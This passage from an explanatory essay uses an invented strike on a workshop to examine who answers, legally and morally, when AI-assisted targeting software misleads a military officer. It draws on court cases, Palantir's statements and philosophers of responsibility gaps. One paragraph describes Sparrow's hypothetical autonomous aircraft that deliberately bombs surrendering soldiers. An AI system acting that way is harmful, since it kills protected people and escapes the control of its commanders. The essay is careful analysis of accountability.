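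| Legal adviser | The file, with its assumption about soldiers | Ask how old the evidence was | Superiors, and the body that licenses lawyers |
| Approving commander | A summary and the lawyer's advice | Refuse, or wait | A court martial, and rarely a war crimes court |
| Pilot | Coordinates and a time | Turn back on seeing something wrong | A court martial |
| State | All of the above, though no one person did | Staffing, rules and purchasing | Other states, and international courts it has accepted |

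The colonel could have stopped the strike on the workshop, but she did not know what was wrong with the label. The integrator's engineers knew about the missing date and the agency knew about the missed checks, but neither group knew that a strike was imminent.

### Claims against the state

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is found at fault. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it. The acts of its armed forces are attributable to it even if they exceed their orders. If its air force dropped the bomb, nobody has to establish whether the software company was acting for the government.

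The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so hitting the wrong building is not automatically a breach. A government could defend a strike if no feasible check would have caught the mistake. It would have more trouble defending this strike, because its own database recorded that nobody had checked the building for years.

Victims' families usually need their own government to bring such a claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. American courts are largely closed to them. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the 290 dead sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that judges could in principle review the Navy's conduct, but it dismissed the claim against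 the government because Congress had kept the government's immunity for combatant activities in wartime. The court added that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot the airliner down deliberately. One judge noted that the United States had paid money to the passengers' estates while making a point of not acknowledging any wrongdoing.

### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

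The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian property. The colonel intended to hit a command post. Under the statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required intent, and the text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Causing excessive civilian harm is a separate crime, but only if the attacker knows the harm will be clearly excessive, and the colonel's file predicted none. The United States has not joined the court.

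Recklessness is harder to classify. In the Galić case of 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians can be a war crime but a negligent one cannot. Lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers recklessness at all. If the screen had shown "last checked 2019" and the colonel had read it, thought the building might well have changed hands, and fired anyway, a prosecutor might have a case under the tribunal's approach. With the actual screen there is almost no case, so software that hides doubts also makes it harder to prosecute the people who approve strikes. A prosecutor would therefore care a great deal about who saw the warnings about old data that, according to CNN, commanders bypassed before the strike on the school in Minab.

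Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. If the analyst, the colonel and the pilot all made honest mistakes, there is no crime for which their general could be liable. The doctrine also does not make the general liable for a detection model's error, because the model is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

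Military discipline has a lower threshold. American military law punishes even negligent dereliction of duty, and treats a killing through culpable negligence as manslaughter. In practice, commanders often choose milder penalties. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. US Central Command's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that this was not a war crime because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and nobody faced criminal charges.

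### Suing an American contractor

The families of those killed in the workshop could not sue the colonel for negligence. American courts once held officers personally liable for acts in war, and in 1804 the Supreme Court ordered a navy captain to pay damages for seizing a Danish ship on orders that turned out to be unlawful. Since 1988, however, a federal statute has generally made the government the defendant when an employee is sued over official work, and the government has wartime immunity. The families could therefore only try to sue the companies.

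In Koohi, the companies that had worked on Aegis won although they had no immunity of their own. The judges reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force at, and that making the manufacturers pay would create such a duty. The case ended early, so no court examined the relatives' claim that defects in the design of Aegis contributed to the crew's mistake.

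In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed contractors' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A suicide bomber employed by a subcontractor of Fluor had injured an American soldier, Winston Hencely, at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the bomber. Lower courts blocked Hencely's lawsuit, ruling that it arose from combat activities under military command. Six of the nine justices disagreed and held that he could sue over conduct that the government had neither ordered nor authorised.

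The justices relied on *Boyle*, a 1988 case about the escape hatch on a Marine helicopter. Federal law protects a supplier of military equipment from a claim over its design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. The helicopter's hatch opened outwards because the contract required it. The court contrasted this with an order for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling capacity. If that machine lacks a safety feature, the maker cannot use the contract as a defence.

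The integrator in the invented case would be like the helicopter maker if officials approved a screen with a single date after the company had warned them about it. It would be closer to the air-conditioner maker if they asked for a shared map and left the display to its engineers. *Boyle* would also generally allow a lawsuit over a stock model. This could matter for MSS, which runs on the same platform Palantir sells commercially, although customers can change much of what appears on the screen.

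Even so, the families would probably lose. Hencely was an American soldier whom a contractor had failed to protect, not a target of American weapons. The Supreme Court's majority did not mention Koohi, so the rule that targets are owed no care may survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists interpretations from the D.C. and Third Circuit appeals courts as examples of what the ruling displaced, but does not discuss Koohi. The families would also have to show that a better screen would have changed the colonel's mind. The military itself decided to bomb, and a lawsuit that challenged that decision directly would fail.

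One of Koohi's reasons for immunity applies poorly to software companies. The judges thought Congress did not want soldiers to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions in combat. That is a good reason to protect the colonel, but an engineer choosing which date a screen will show works in an office, months before a war, and has time to be careful.

Evidence would be another obstacle. The records of what the colonel saw are probably classified, and the government can ask a court to exclude state secrets. In Hencely, the three dissenting justices objected that such trials could expose sensitive documents and put commanders under cross-examination. Those are real risks, but a trial may be the only way for families to learn how the workshop became a target.

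Foreign victims lost another route in June 2026. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law, and since 2004 the Supreme Court had allowed for some modern human rights claims under it. The court ended that in *Cisco v. Doe*, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains. On 28 August an appeals court applied the ruling and overturned a $42 million verdict against CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. A jury had found CACI liable for conspiring to torture three detainees. By then the case had lasted 18 years and survived more than twenty motions to dismiss, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by the plaintiffs'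 lawyers. If the statute no longer supports a claim over a proven conspiracy to torture, it won't support one over a badly designed screen.

Claims under ordinary state law remain possible. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that, after Hencely, defence contractors were expected to rethink how they handle risk and price their contracts. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore contractors' protection by statute, or narrow it further.

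### Palantir's position

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told the BBC in a spring 2026 interview, republished by MyJoyOnline, that responsibility for how people use Maven's output must always remain "with the military organisation". The BBC asked what would happen if commanders under time pressure ordered their officers to rubber-stamp that output. Mosley replied that this was a question for Palantir's military customers, who decide who makes which decisions, and added, "That's not our role." The Pentagon declined to tell the BBC who would be held responsible if something went wrong, citing operational security.

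The best argument for Mosley's position is in Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). After a strike, a superior can ask the officer who approved it whether she reasonably believed the target was a combatant, why she accepted the risk to civilians and whether she followed procedure, and then hold her accountable for mistakes. Nobody can ask these questions of a rule in a program that is wrong a known percentage of the time.

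Clear authority also has practical advantages. An officer who can pass part of the blame to a supplier has less reason to check the supplier's work, and a supplier that answered for each strike would reasonably want a say in which ones go ahead.

The objection is that the officer can judge only what she sees, which the supplier has helped to decide. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that treating these systems as mere tools has led people to underestimate their effect on targeting decisions. Questioning the colonel after the workshop strike would establish that she acted reasonably on a date that misled her, but it would not involve the people who chose to display only that date.

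Palantir has accepted much of this objection. Its submission to the Lords assigns "a great deal of responsibility" to the engineers who build such systems. It also recommends interfaces that enable, or even require, users to question the data and logic behind an important conclusion. In a letter to a human rights organisation, Palantir (2025) wrote that it was responsible for building workflows informed by its customers' obligations under the laws of war. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance*, part of its product manual, extends ethical considerations beyond models to user interfaces and human decision-making. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has also stressed the company's part in the system, telling Fortune (2026) during the Anthropic dispute, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

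A similar argument has arisen over Palantir's civilian work. *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a 2020 company blog post that describes Palantir as a "data processor, not a data controller" whose customers decide what happens to their data. The centre argues that this contradicts Palantir's human rights policy, which commits the company to UN principles requiring businesses to look for harms their products may cause and to act on them.

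Mosley and his critics are partly talking about different things. The colonel answers for approving the strike on the evidence she had, and the integrator answers for whether its product presented that evidence fairly. Blaming one does not require excusing the other, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Mosley's reply in the interview reasonably explains who decides to strike, but it leaves out the company's responsibility for its design. How serious that responsibility is depends on who chose the display, since a military customer may have removed the second date itself.

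### Responsibility gaps and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can fairly answer for what a machine does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use does not meet this condition, because its behaviour depends on experience that neither its maker nor its operator chose. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

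This argument does not fit most detection models well. As Palantir told the Lords, developers normally fix a model's parameters after training and change them only in an update. The version that mislabelled the vans could therefore have been tested on a few hundred others. The test would have given an error rate, though it would not have predicted the mistake in this yard. Whoever put the model into service can answer for accepting that error rate.

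In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commander took a risk by sending it but did not choose this attack. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

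In the workshop case, a person did choose the target, so Sparrow's gap does not formally appear. It could still appear in practice if officers approved so many targets, with so little information, that the choice was theirs in name only. They might then take the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. Here the person takes the blame, which protects the technology.

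One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. A presidential commission called their actions the major factor in turning the fault into a serious accident, though it also criticised their training and the design of the control room. The date next to the workshop's label similarly misled the colonel, who read the correct date of the detection as the date of the intelligence on the building.

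The law makes such an outcome more likely, since the analyst, the colonel and the pilot are subject to military discipline, while the integrator may never face a court. But Kunduz suggests that the person nearest the strike is often punished lightly. The greater danger for the victims' families may be that nobody is held responsible.

Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that the military chain of command already solves the problem. Its purpose is to distribute responsibility between levels and to limit what subordinates may do, so the people who build, authorise and deploy a weapon can all answer for it. Palantir takes a similar view in its submission, writing that commanders must understand where an autonomous weapon works and accept accountability for everything it does once they deploy it.

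This reply is convincing when a commander knows the tool's error rate and is free not to use it. But the colonel had to use the software her headquarters had given her, and nobody had told her how often its labels were out of date. By Schulzke's reasoning, we can trace responsibility past her to the officials who bought the system, the staff who set the threshold and whoever decided that six minutes was enough for an analyst. They are morally responsible for those choices, so there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. None of them committed a war crime, though, and the families cannot sue them, so they may face no consequences.

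### Proposed remedies

A versioned record would let investigators reconstruct what the colonel's screen showed when she approved the strike. A log of her clicks is not enough, because the data, the model and the layout may all have changed by the time anyone investigates. The record would need to include what was hidden as well as what was visible. If the 2019 date was nowhere in the interface, investigators would need to question whoever designed or configured it. If the date was behind a closed tab, they would want to know whether her training had told her to open it. If it was next to the label, she would have much more to explain. The record would help a careful officer defend herself as much as it would help a prosecutor. Storing it would probably be easier than getting the armed forces to let someone independent see it.

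Naming an owner for each threshold would make discipline possible where it now tends to fail. To convict someone of dereliction, an American court martial must find that the accused had a particular duty and knew, or should have known, about it. If several people can change a threshold, nobody clearly has that duty. A major who had signed for the threshold, with the latest test results attached, would have to explain why she lowered it. The database needs a named owner too, because the strike on the workshop resulted as much from a missed check as from a low threshold. Headquarters might give the job to a junior officer with no power to slow the work down, which would create another crumple zone. The owner therefore needs the authority to take detections off the nomination list.

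Incident reporting could prevent later mistakes even if nobody were punished for this one. If an analyst at another headquarters had noticed a month earlier that a detection made old entries look new, a report could have led to a search for every target with the same problem. NASA runs a confidential reporting system of this kind for American civil aviation, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can generally avoid a penalty. Armed forces would have to offer similar protection, because few analysts will report a near miss that could end their careers. The protection should not cover recklessness or attempts to hide a mistake, and victims' families would understandably object if it became a way to avoid investigating deaths.

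Contracts could directly require suppliers to make the screen show when someone last checked the evidence, to report known defects and to preserve records for investigators. After Hencely, such terms would also matter to third parties, because a supplier that departs from its instructions is easier to sue. Palantir itself told the Lords that regulation should emphasise developers' responsibility for long-term maintenance and "product liabilities".

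Precise terms can also protect the supplier, because the *Boyle* defence may cover a bad design if officials specified every detail of the screen and the company delivered it. This does not necessarily weaken accountability, since a named official will have approved the design. Indemnities are more troubling. American law lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks. If it does, a successful lawsuit might compensate the families without giving the company a reason to change anything.

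The NYU centre wants Palantir to go further by writing limits on use into its contracts, auditing how customers use its products and ending contracts when it finds misuse. But President Trump's June memorandum is meant to stop vendors from disabling military software. Palantir could still warn the Pentagon that a headquarters was approving targets on outdated evidence, but it would have little power to stop the approvals.
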